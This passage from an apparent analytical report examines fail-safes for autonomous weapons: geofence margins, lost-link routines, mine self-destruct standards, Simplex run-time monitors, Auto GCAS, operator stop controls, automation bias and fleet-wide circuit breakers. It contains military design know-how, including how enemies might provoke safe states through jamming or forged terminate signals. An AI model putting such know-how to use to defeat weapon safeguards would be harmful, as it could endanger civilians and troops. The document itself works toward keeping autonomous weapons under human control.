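Designers can build the commander's limits on time and area into the software. The limit on area, or geofence, needs a margin. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second and its position estimate may be wrong by 50 metres. It covers 15 metres during a half-second delay before it starts turning, and a turn at a 45-degree bank has a radius of about 92 metres. The software therefore has to order the turn about 157 metres inside the boundary. If the drone carries a missile that flies another two kilometres, the designer has to apply the limit to the missile as well.

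Jamming can shrink the usable area. A drone without satellite signals has to estimate its position from its own motion, and the error grows with time. If it grows by one metre a second, an initial error of 50 metres becomes 200 metres after two and a half minutes and 650 metres after ten. The designer can have the drone hold fire once the possible error exceeds 200 metres.

A time limit is a good backup because an onboard clock works without any outside signal. It also keeps the drone from relying for long on old information about who is in the area. But a short limit will send many drones home before they have found anything.

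### When the link drops

A lost-link routine is a preset series of steps for a weapon that can no longer hear its operator. For a reusable drone that hunts vehicles, it might run as follows:

1. Hold fire and cancel any stored attack orders.
2. Climb and circle for up to two minutes, since height often improves radio contact.
3. If the link returns, send the drone's position and wait for fresh approval before attacking.
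4. If it doesn't return, disarm and fly home by a route that avoids friendly troops.
5. If the drone can't reach home, land with the warhead disarmed.

Cancelling stored orders first prevents the drone from resuming an old attack after a friendly patrol has arrived. Disarming before the flight home makes a crash on the way less likely to kill anyone.

The drone must also have enough battery left after the two-minute wait to fly home. From 12 kilometres away, the return takes 400 seconds at 30 metres a second, or 600 seconds against a headwind of 10 metres a second. A fixed reserve of 500 seconds is enough in calm air, but in that headwind the drone would come down two kilometres short. The software should calculate the reserve from the measured wind.

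### Mines that expire

Self-destructing landmines, which armed forces have long used, must become safe without a communications link or an operator. The rules for them are in *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. UN texts from 2025 and 2026 discuss the same idea for autonomous weapons.

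The protocol defines three features. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the mine. A self-neutralisation mechanism makes the mine inoperable but leaves it in one piece. Self-deactivation means that an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good. Self-deactivation makes a good backup because the battery only has to run down, with no mechanism that has to work at the end.

The technical annex sets two limits for antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days, counting the effect of the backup. Antipersonnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits unless they lie inside a marked, guarded area that keeps civilians out. Anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance need self-destruct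 and backup devices only "to the extent feasible", and the annex sets no percentage limits for them.

The chance that both devices fail is

P(both fail) = P(self-destruction fails) × P(backup fails, given that self-destruction failed)

If 10 percent of the mines fail to self-destruct, the most allowed, the backup may fail in no more than one in 100 of those mines, because 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. At those limits, 1,000 out of 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct and ten still work after 120 days.

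This result doesn't hold if the two devices fail from a shared cause. Suppose the backup still fails in 1 percent of all mines, but always because of a defect that also disables self-destruction. Then 100 of the 10,000 mines stay active, ten times the limit. Separate tests of the devices would show the same 10 percent and 1 percent as before. Only tests of complete mines would reveal the problem, and it would take 2,995 of them without a failure to show a rate below one in 1,000.

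Cold is a plausible shared cause. A cold battery delivers less current, which could stop the self-destruct charge from firing. It also loses its charge more slowly, so the mine could still be working in spring. Temperature has also complicated the testing of other munitions. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, a report by Congress's auditors, mentions rockets with a 23 percent dud rate in tests at -25°F. The Army had not repeated the tests at Gulf War temperatures, so it could not use them to predict the dud rate in the Gulf.

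### Who accepted the mine standard

The protocol took effect in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. A state could delay the two limits for up to nine years for mines it already had, and China and Pakistan did so. During the delay, that state's scattered mines had to meet only one of the two requirements, so the chance of a mine staying live depended on one failure rate instead of the product of two.

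The United States accepted the standard and went further. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) requires every activated American mine, including anti-vehicle and hand-laid ones, to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a backup. Some self-destruct after two hours or 48 hours. An interim policy from the renamed Department of War (2025) keeps those rules but sets no geographic limits on the mines' use.

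Other states have not joined the protocol, including Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, which Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) names among recent users of antipersonnel mines. Many more governments consider the standard too weak. The 162 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have given up antipersonnel mines altogether, no matter how reliably they expire. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, which weakened that consensus. Ukraine is still a member, but it has used new antipersonnel mines against Russia, including types delivered by drone.

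### How the mines performed

American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The stated failure rate was 0.01 percent, which would have left about 12 duds. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the watchdog group POGO, uses a later GAO report to argue that the real rate was higher. It also cites government studies that found dud rates of 7 percent and more than 10 percent for RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired from artillery.

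The Department of Defense's *Reply by DoD to GAO Report* (2004) disputed the evidence, arguing that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded munitions and so made the mines appear to fail more often than they did. The objection is reasonable, since clearance crews found many kinds of dud on the same ground. A dud mine also isn't necessarily live, because it may never have armed or its battery may have died as intended. The Gulf War evidence is therefore good reason to doubt the 0.01 percent figure, but it doesn't show whether the mines would have met the limit of one in 1,000 still functioning.

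Some of the doubt came from within the armed forces. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch in the 1990s that many officers had privately said they would never use scattered mines near their own soldiers. The testimony is second-hand and was published by an opponent of mines, but the officers had reason to take the risk seriously because they would have had to walk on the ground afterwards.

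Army Recognition reported that by 2020 the Pentagon put the chance of an American mine staying active past its set time at six in a million. Confirming that figure directly would require testing about 500,000 mines without a failure. The figure probably comes from multiplying the failure rates of separate devices, which is valid only if the devices fail independently.

A self-destruct mechanism can hurt people even when it works. In March 2026, American forces may have dropped BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines close to Iranian villages, according to Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026). US Central Command declined to comment when CBS News asked. TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026) notes that crews can set these mines to self-destruct after, for example, four hours. A mine that explodes on schedule won't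 endanger farmers the following year, but it may kill a villager standing beside it. For a weapon that lands among civilians, the better safe state is often neutralisation, which disables the weapon without exploding it.

### Run-time monitors

Unlike a mine, which can only expire, a moving weapon can also steer away from danger before it does any harm. A run-time monitor, the simple overriding component from the assurance case, makes the weapon steer away. In the best-known arrangement, called Simplex, a complex controller (perhaps a neural network) normally runs the vehicle. A simple backup controller can perform one safe manoeuvre, and a switch selects which controller is in charge.

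Many times a second, the monitor predicts where the complex controller's next command would put the vehicle and checks whether the backup could still rescue the vehicle from there. If so, the command goes through; otherwise, the switch hands control to the backup.

Hobbs and colleagues use a car heading for a wall to explain why the check has to look ahead. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but nothing can save it. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate a, and the wall is at distance d, the car can stop in time only when its speed v satisfies

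v² ≤ 2ad

If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second and a wall is 50 metres away, the highest safe speed is about 28 metres per second. The monitor needs only the distance, the speed and the strength of the brakes, regardless of how the complex controller works or what its goal is.

Engineers can therefore update the complex software without verifying the monitor again. This reduces the problem of updates undermining earlier tests, but only for hazards the monitor covers. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, and they advise against using a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole job. A monitor costs money, has parts that can fail, and can give an attacker another way in.

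ASTM, an international standards body, built the first edition of its F3269 standard for uncrewed aircraft around Simplex. The second edition also allows other designs. The standard lets one aircraft have several backups, which can conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at once. One American design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may pull up and cross the boundary. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. On an armed drone, the designer should at least have the system block the weapon until the drone is back inside the boundary.

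Designers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. Some monitors return it as soon as the danger has passed. Others are latched, so the backup stays in control until a further condition is met, such as an operator's approval. Latching makes sense for a drone that has just tried to attack a friendly vehicle, because whatever caused the attempt may still be present.

A sudden switch can be rough on the aircraft and its pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a smoother system that blends the two commands:

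actual command = (1 - λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ is 0 when the aircraft is well away from any limit and rises towards 1 as it gets close. The team flew the system on the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in the dogfighting tests, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on g-force, altitude and area every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Fourteen successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent. A mathematical proof that the limits will hold is stronger evidence, but the proof depends on how accurately the equations describe the aircraft. In these flights the system supervised a human pilot rather than AI.

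### Pulling up before the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has the best record of any monitor in combat aircraft. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it level and pulls up.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

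The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, perhaps because the manufacturer counted later. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths. That figure is the developer's own estimate, but the individual rescues are unusually direct evidence that the system works, since it records data each time it takes over.

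Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions only third. For example, the system must not act during landing or refuelling, or when a part it depends on has failed. A system that pilots switch off can't prevent collisions, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do that. To decide when the system should act, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that it should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. Weapons monitors will face the same pressure, because troops will look for a way to turn off a monitor that blocks too many legitimate attacks.

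### Why civilians are harder to monitor

"Do not hit the ground" is an easy rule to monitor because the ground is mapped and doesn't move. The aircraft can measure its own height and speed, and pulling up almost always helps. Engineers can express all of this in a few equations and check them.

The rule "do not hit a civilian" has none of these advantages, because civilians move and no map shows where they are. To find them, the monitor would have to recognise people in camera images, the same difficult task the main software may get wrong. A monitor that used a second learned model would no longer be simple. If both models learned from similar images, they might miss the same people, much as one defect can disable both devices in a mine.

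The problem is easier for self-driving cars. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites work on avoiding collisions even when a car's obstacle detection fails. A car should avoid almost anything solid, so its monitor doesn't need to distinguish a child from a rubbish bin. But a weapon has to hit some objects and spare others. A monitor that blocked every attack near a person would protect civilians, but it would also prevent attacks on enemy soldiers. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing, which may not be visible.

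Designers can still program the weapon to check simpler conditions that make civilian deaths less likely. The software can check a target's coordinates against a map of hospitals and schools, or block an attack outside a set area. A weapon for use against warships could reject any target shorter than 80 metres, which would spare most fishing boats. Such rules work best where civilians are rare and targets have measurable features, as at sea. In a town, much of the danger to civilians remains because military and civilian cars can be the same model and use the same streets.

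### Provoking the safe state

An enemy who learns what a weapon does after a failure can try to cause that failure. If drones go home when they lose their link, a cheap jammer could turn back a whole attack. If they follow a fixed route home, the enemy can wait along it. An enemy could also imitate the signal of a friendly aircraft to stop a ship's gun from firing. Keeping these responses secret helps only temporarily, since the enemy will eventually capture a drone or see enough of them turn around.

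Designers can reduce the problem by varying the waiting times and routes home, and by requiring two independent signs of trouble before the weapon gives up its mission. They can also disable only the functions that depend on whatever has failed. If a drone loses its link after its operator has picked out a truck, it could finish that attack, as some Ukrainian drones can, while its software blocks it from choosing a new target. The drone might still hit a truck that the operator would have spared at the last moment.

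If the drones had no safe state, the enemy could provoke them into attacking the wrong target, perhaps by luring them towards friendly troops or civilians. That would be worse than a provoked retreat, which wastes a flight but leaves the drone able to try again.

The objection still has force. On the worse of the earlier estimates, a drone that lost its link near a friendly patrol would attack a friendly vehicle about once in 100 flights. If jamming affected 100 such drones, sending them all home would save about one friendly vehicle and give up 100 attacks. A commander whose position was about to fall might reasonably let them continue. The safe state should therefore depend on the mission. Auto GCAS already lets pilots choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying. A drone could have a similar setting for a battlefield without civilians, with a record of who selected it and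 why. Drones that lose their link over a town should turn back, because a truck attacked by mistake may be full of families.

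## Giving operators a stop control that works

An automatic fail-safe acts only on failures that the weapon can detect. A drone that misidentifies a school bus as an armoured vehicle may have a good link, a full battery and an accurate position, so none of its fail-safes will trip. A person watching might call off the attack, but only if they notice the mistake in time and have the authority to act, and if the order reaches the weapon and the weapon responds to it.

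The stop control works only when all five of these conditions hold. If each holds 95 percent of the time and they fail independently, the control works about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). If the failures tend to coincide, it works more often overall, but it may then fail mostly under heavy jamming, when operators are likely to need it.

### Testing the five conditions

To notice a mistake, an operator needs information that could contradict the software. If the screen shows only a symbol marked "armoured vehicle", a wrong label looks the same as a right one. The test with planted wrong targets can check for this problem if testers also time how long operators take to catch each one. The number of weapons an operator watches also matters. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers watch on-screen drone swarms of varying size,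 name the colour of a drone that has disappeared, and rate their workload. A test team could use the same method to find out how many drones one soldier can watch.

Testers can find out how much time operators need by varying the length of the warning. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave drivers who were busy with another task 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over from an automated car. In the drone experiment from *Don't blame me* (2026), an alarm sounded, the video ran for ten more seconds, and participants then had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A military team could shorten the warning until operators began to fail, then design the weapon to give them more time than that.

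An operator who sees a mistake may wait for permission to act. If only an officer in another building can call off an attack, the phone call adds to the stopping time. An operator who expects punishment for wasting a missile may also hesitate. Testers can run a drill in which a junior operator sees a doubtful target while the senior officer is out of reach, and count how many operators stop the attack on their own. They should repeat the drill just after a crew handover, when each crew may think the other is in charge.

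Testers should try the link at its longest range and under the heaviest jamming the team expects, and count how many stop orders arrive and how late they are. The weapon should acknowledge each order, so that an operator who gets no reply knows to try another way. Stopping a weapon is easier when its crew is close by. Scharre noted in 2016 that supervised weapons then in use were on ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard. The weapons' controls ran through wires, and someone could physically disable the weapon if the controls failed.

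A stop order that reaches the system may still do nothing if it has to pass through the software that has gone wrong. Testers should check for this by freezing or overloading the main computer and then sending a stop order. They should also send orders at each stage of an attack to find the last moment at which one works. That moment depends on the weapon, since a drone can break off a dive but nobody can recall an ordinary shell after it is fired.

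### A time budget

Suppose a gun engages a new target every 5 seconds, and a fault makes it choose the wrong ones. The operator needs 20 seconds to notice, 10 to decide and 2 to transmit the order, so the gun stops 32 seconds after its first wrong engagement. The number of further engagements in that time is

(time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit) / time between engagements

Here that is 32/5 = 6.4, so the gun engages six more times before it stops. All these figures are illustrative, but they can be used to compare remedies.

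| Change | Time to stop | Further engagements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds | 6 |
| Faster radio: transmit in 0.5 seconds | 30.5 seconds | 6 |
| Quicker decision: decide in 5 seconds | 27 seconds | 5 |
| Better alarm: notice in 5 seconds | 17 seconds | 3 |
| Slower firing: one engagement every 20 seconds | 32 seconds | 1 |
| Pre-set limit: pause for approval after every two engagements | Does not depend on the operator noticing | 1 at most |
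| Operator must phone for permission, which takes another minute | 92 seconds | 18 |

Slower firing and the pre-set limit help most, and a faster radio doesn't help. Slower firing suits a drone that hunts trucks, but a ship could be sunk if its gun fires too slowly to stop several missiles in half a minute. A limit of two engagements would create the same risk, so the crew would have to set the limit high enough for the largest attack they expect, which would make it less protective. For such a gun, a better alarm may be the most useful change. The limit also fails if the operator approves the next two engagements without looking.

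The budget should include slow responses as well as average ones. Suppose nine in ten operators notice within 20 seconds and the tenth takes a minute. The average number of further engagements rises only from six to about seven, but 14 occur when the slow operator is in charge.

### Flight termination on test ranges

The most mature stop controls are on test ranges. A flight termination system ends the flight of a missile or drone that could endanger people, for example by cutting its thrust, breaking it up or moving its control surfaces so it can't glide. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), or RCC 319, sets the requirements for American ranges. They apply whenever a range's safety office decides a vehicle needs such a system.

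The system has its own power and its own radio receiver, which sends the terminate signal straight to the arming devices. A failure elsewhere in the vehicle must not disable the system. No single failure inside it may do so either, so most parts come in pairs, with separate cables and batteries. Designers mount the two sets apart so that damage to one spares the other.

In 95 percent of directions around the vehicle, the radio signal must be at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable operation, or about 16 times that power. The receiver accepts a terminate order only after a valid arm order, so a stray signal is less likely to destroy a healthy missile.

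The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating this directly would take 2,995 trials without a failure. Instead, the Range Commanders Council considers the requirement met if developers comply with the standard, including its design rules, component tests and a check of the whole system before flight. The figure is therefore a prediction based on good engineering rather than a measurement from repeated flight terminations.

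The rules on who can operate the system are just as strict. Range safety staff control it and can operate the console themselves, and the team whose missile is flying can't activate anything without their approval. This means the decision to destroy the missile isn't made by someone whose programme depends on a successful test.

Combat weapons seldom carry the kind of flight termination system used on test ranges, probably because war removes most of the conditions that make it work. A range controls its own transmitters and can clear people from the area where a vehicle may fall. A weapon over enemy territory may be out of radio range or have its signal jammed, and its wreckage could land on anyone. RCC 319 lists the frequencies that American ranges commonly use, which helps people planning a test but would also help an enemy in war. An enemy who forged the terminate order could destroy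 a whole attack. Encryption makes forgery harder but doesn't prevent jamming. Duplicate receivers, batteries and cables also add weight and cost, which matter most on small, cheap drones.

These are good reasons not to copy the whole system, but designers could still borrow parts of it. A drone could carry a small separate receiver that blocks its fuze without going through the main computer. A false or forged order would then stop one attack, and the drone might still fly home.

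### Experiments on trust in automation

Even a perfect radio link doesn't help if the operator believes the machine when it is wrong. This error is called automation bias, relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

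People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures combine good and bad advice, so they measure willingness to follow the AI, not how often it misled people. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got every round wrong.

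*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a military version of the study, which gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compares the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants had enough information to check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. Those percentages count every round with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

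Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate their distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds in which they should have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of the conditions). The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

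The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but the study can't show that military training caused it. The civilians had taken the test three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers. The cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task in practice, although the adjusted rates allow for those two differences.

More importantly, neither experiment tested whether people notice a mistake without a prompt. Every participant who received advice also got a reminder of their first answer and a chance to change it. Someone supervising an autonomous gun may have to notice without any reminder that it is firing at the wrong thing.

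### The human as fail-safe

Scharre argues that people make good fail-safes because they can tell when a situation is strange, even if nobody planned for it. Petrov did so when he doubted that a nuclear attack would involve only five missiles. Scharre's best example involving a weapon is from April 1999, during the Kosovo war, when an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered it into an empty field.

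People can also keep one mistake from becoming many. The Patriot crews failed to prevent the two shoot-downs in Iraq, but they regained control afterwards. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous battery with the same faults could have kept firing on friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. The American C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has both automatic and human safeguards. Its software blocks fire around friendly aircraft, and an operator must confirm each target before the gun can engage.

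The objection is that many supervisors supervise in name only. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit written with 49 specialists, defines human agency as being able to foresee a system's effects, decide in time and act in a way that changes its use. It distinguishes genuine agency from nominal agency. An operator with a stop button but no time to press it has only nominal agency. Scharre similarly argues that a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car at motorway speed only the illusion of control.

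Boredom can leave a supervisor in control in name only, even when there is plenty of time to intervene. If a weapon makes one mistake in 10,000 engagements and an operator watches 100 a day, the operator will see a mistake about once every 100 days. Better software makes it harder to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies.

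Overloading an operator has the same result. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention every two minutes, six drones take up all of the operator's time. The operator then has no time to investigate anything unusual, and a seventh drone would go unwatched.

People can also intervene when they shouldn't. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. In 2009 the autopilot on an Air France airliner disengaged after the aircraft's speed sensors froze. Scharre recounts that the aircraft was flying normally until the pilots misread the situation and stalled it, killing all 228 people aboard. A test of a stop control should therefore count unnecessary stops as well as missed ones, especially when the weapon is defending people.

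The case for a human fail-safe is strong for slow attacks on a few targets but weak for rapid fire at many. The F-15E crew had good conditions for human judgment, with one weapon to watch, a live picture and direct control of the steering, yet they still needed nine seconds from the first clear picture to decide to turn the weapon away. A supervisor watching a dozen weapons through labels on a screen has none of those advantages. Scharre accepts that a person may add nothing when time is very short, citing fast chess, where human help can make a computer play worse.

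### What design and training can repair

A good alarm reduces the need for constant attention. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025), a paper on civilian drones, recommends clear indicators of the software's confidence and alerts that grow more urgent as a problem develops. But software can be wrong even when its confidence is high, so a weapon also needs alarms that don't depend on that confidence. For example, an alarm might sound whenever a target is within 300 metres of a friendly unit's last known position. However, operators will start to ignore the alarms if too many are false.

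Testers can compare alarms fairly by showing every operator the same mission. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), operators watched a simulated robot explore a tunnel and could intervene once. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so every operator saw the same behaviour until they intervened. A weapons team could replay a mission containing a wrong target, showing each version of the display to a different group of operators.

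The display can also make operators check the machine's output independently. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, designs that do this are the most effective, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A display could show the camera image first, ask for the operator's judgment and only then reveal the software's label. This takes several seconds, so it suits planned strikes better than missile defence.

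Operators trained to identify vehicles unaided have a better chance of catching a wrong label. Training should also teach soldiers where the software fails, based on its test results. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, while testing made little difference to the young civilians. A short introduction to AI may not be enough, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most willing to follow it. Their study compared different people, though, so it doesn't show that a short course would make any one soldier more trusting.

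Realistic drills are probably more useful. Patriot operators now train on scenarios like the 2003 shoot-downs, according to Scharre. Drills can also show junior operators that their commanders will support them when they stop an attack for a good reason. But an operator who needs 32 seconds to respond can't stop a ten-second engagement in time, even with better displays or drills. For that weapon, designers have to slow the firing or set limits that work without the operator.

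### When the weapon has no link

Jamming or seawater can cut off all contact between an operator and a weapon. Scharre describes three sets of rules for an uncrewed vehicle that has lost contact. Under "fail-safe" rules, it may attack only targets that a person has already approved. Under "fail-dangerous" rules, it may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. Under "fail-deadly" rules, it may choose and attack new targets. A lost-link routine carries out whichever rules the commander selected, so the commander has to decide before launch what the vehicle may do if it loses contact.

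Contact is often only partly lost. A stop order takes far less data than video, so it may get through when video can't. But an operator without video may see no reason to send the order. Scharre expects capable militaries to keep some jam-resistant communications over limited distances, so one solution is to station the operator in a nearby vehicle. The operator may then have enough information to judge an attack, but will also be closer to the enemy.

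Cutting the link removes the operator's chance to stop an attack. Some designers might prefer to cut it anyway so that an enemy can't use it to take over the weapon, but Scharre replies that malicious software can also get in during maintenance.

Without a communications link to the weapon, the commander has to limit the area, the time and the number of targets before launch. The number of wrong attacks possible depends partly on the weapon. A single-use munition such as the Harpy can make only one, while a reusable drone with eight missiles could make eight. The commander also needs recent information about who is in the area, because nobody can cancel the attack if a convoy of refugees arrives after launch.

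A commander can still decide whether to launch the next weapon. If 100 single-use drones share a fault and take off together, all 100 may attack the wrong targets. If they leave in groups of ten, and a reconnaissance aircraft checks the results each time, the commander has a chance to hold back the other 90. Launching in groups makes the attack take longer and gives the enemy more warning. It also works only if the reconnaissance crew can see what the drones hit and report it before the next group leaves.

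## Circuit breakers that halt many systems at once

A commander who launches drones in groups can hold back the later groups, but only if someone sees what the first group hit. A circuit breaker avoids relying on that observer by setting in advance the conditions that will stop a whole force. The idea comes from stock exchanges, where trading halts have calmed some crashes and worsened others.

### The flash crash

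On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 10 percent within minutes. The official inquiry traced the fall to a fund manager's program selling E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. According to Scharre, the program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. Other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to the falling price, which then fell faster.

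Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm the program sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover. The program kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose.

The SEC, the US stock market regulator, also dates the rebound from that pause in its 2010 slides. The timing suggests that even a very short halt can break a loop between fast programs, though it doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The cause of the crash is still disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market that day, and outside researchers think several factors combined to cause the crash.

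### The halts that followed

According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency approved trading halts for single stocks on a trial basis in June 2010. In May 2012 it approved revised market-wide halts, which depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Level | Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | At or after 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 percent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
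| 2 | 13 percent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can happen only once a day. The exchanges imposed a market-wide halt on 9 March 2020, according to JD Supra. Traders know the index, thresholds and length of each halt in advance, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether prices still make sense.

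### From flash crash to "flash war"

Scharre proposed a military version in April 2015, in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. He feared that a malfunction, a cyberattack or an unexpected interaction could make many autonomous weapons fail at once. They might kill friendly troops on a large scale or, in the worst case, start a "flash war" that nobody intended. "Human circuit breakers" would halt a system that began to fail.

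According to the 2016 report on operational risk, having a person approve each engagement separates it from the next, so one failure can't lead directly to many. The report also argues that militaries should add up the damage that all weapons of one type could do before anyone corrected them.

Scharre's circuit breaker is a person, so it is only as quick and alert as that person. A preset rule can take effect even when everyone is busy. It can also add up events across a force to catch problems that no single operator would notice.

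### Designing one for a force

Suppose twenty automatic guns protect a busy stretch of the front line against drones. They all run the same software, and together they engage an average of two targets a minute. Friendly drones and helicopters use the same airspace. All the figures for these guns are illustrative.

The designer first decides what to measure. No single quantity is enough.

| Measure | What it can catch | What it can miss |
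|---|---|---|
| Engagements per minute | A fault that makes many guns fire at once | A fault that adds only a few wrong engagements |
| Ammunition used | A gun that keeps firing at one target, which counts as a single engagement | A weapon that needs only one shot to do serious harm |
| Attacks near friendly positions | Guns about to hit their own side | Friendly aircraft whose reported position is out of date |

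Each measure needs its own threshold. For attacks near friendly positions, the threshold can be a single incident. If the software orders a gun to fire within 300 metres of a friendly helicopter's reported position, an earlier safeguard has already failed, and the other 19 guns may be about to fire near friendly positions too.

A halt should cover every gun with the same software version, including those that have worked properly so far, because a software fault is likely to be in every copy. That could leave the whole front undefended. A force could avoid this by running different software on half its guns, but it would then have to test and maintain two versions.

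Halted guns can still track targets, and they can fire if a person approves each shot. The designer may also want to let them fire in self-defense without approval, but this is risky. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves against a missile. A fault that makes friendly aircraft look like incoming weapons would trigger the self-defense exception every time, so the exception should apply only when a separate sensor also detects an attack.

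Stock exchanges restart automatically after 15 minutes, which gives traders time to think again, but a software fault will still be there after 15 minutes. Someone outside the gun crews, such as the area's air-defence commander, should have to see what caused the halt before approving a restart. Restarting also requires care, as shown by the F/A-18 shoot-down, which followed a Patriot battery's switch from standby to "ready". It would be safer to restart two or three guns first, with a person approving each shot.

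### Setting the threshold

If engagements happen independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of exactly k of them in one minute follows the Poisson formula:

P(k) = λᵏe^(-λ) / k!

With λ = 2, the chance of 8 or more in a given minute is 0.11 percent. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a breaker that trips at 8 would halt healthy guns about 1.6 times a day.

If a fault adds ten wrong engagements a minute, raising the average to 12, the same breaker trips in 91 percent of minutes. A lower threshold would catch the fault more often but would also cause more trips when there is no fault.

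| Trips at | False trips at 2 a minute | Chance of tripping in a minute at 12 | Average time to trip at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 24 a day | 98 percent | 1.0 minutes |
| 8 or more | 1.6 a day | 91 percent | 1.1 minutes |
| 10 or more | One in 15 days | 76 percent | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 or more | One in 17 months | 54 percent | 1.9 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 delays the halt by about 13 seconds, which allows roughly two more wrong engagements each time the fault appears, but it cuts false trips from 1.6 a day to about two a month. Crews who see a false trip every day will look for a way to switch the breaker off, so the higher threshold is better unless the fault is very common.

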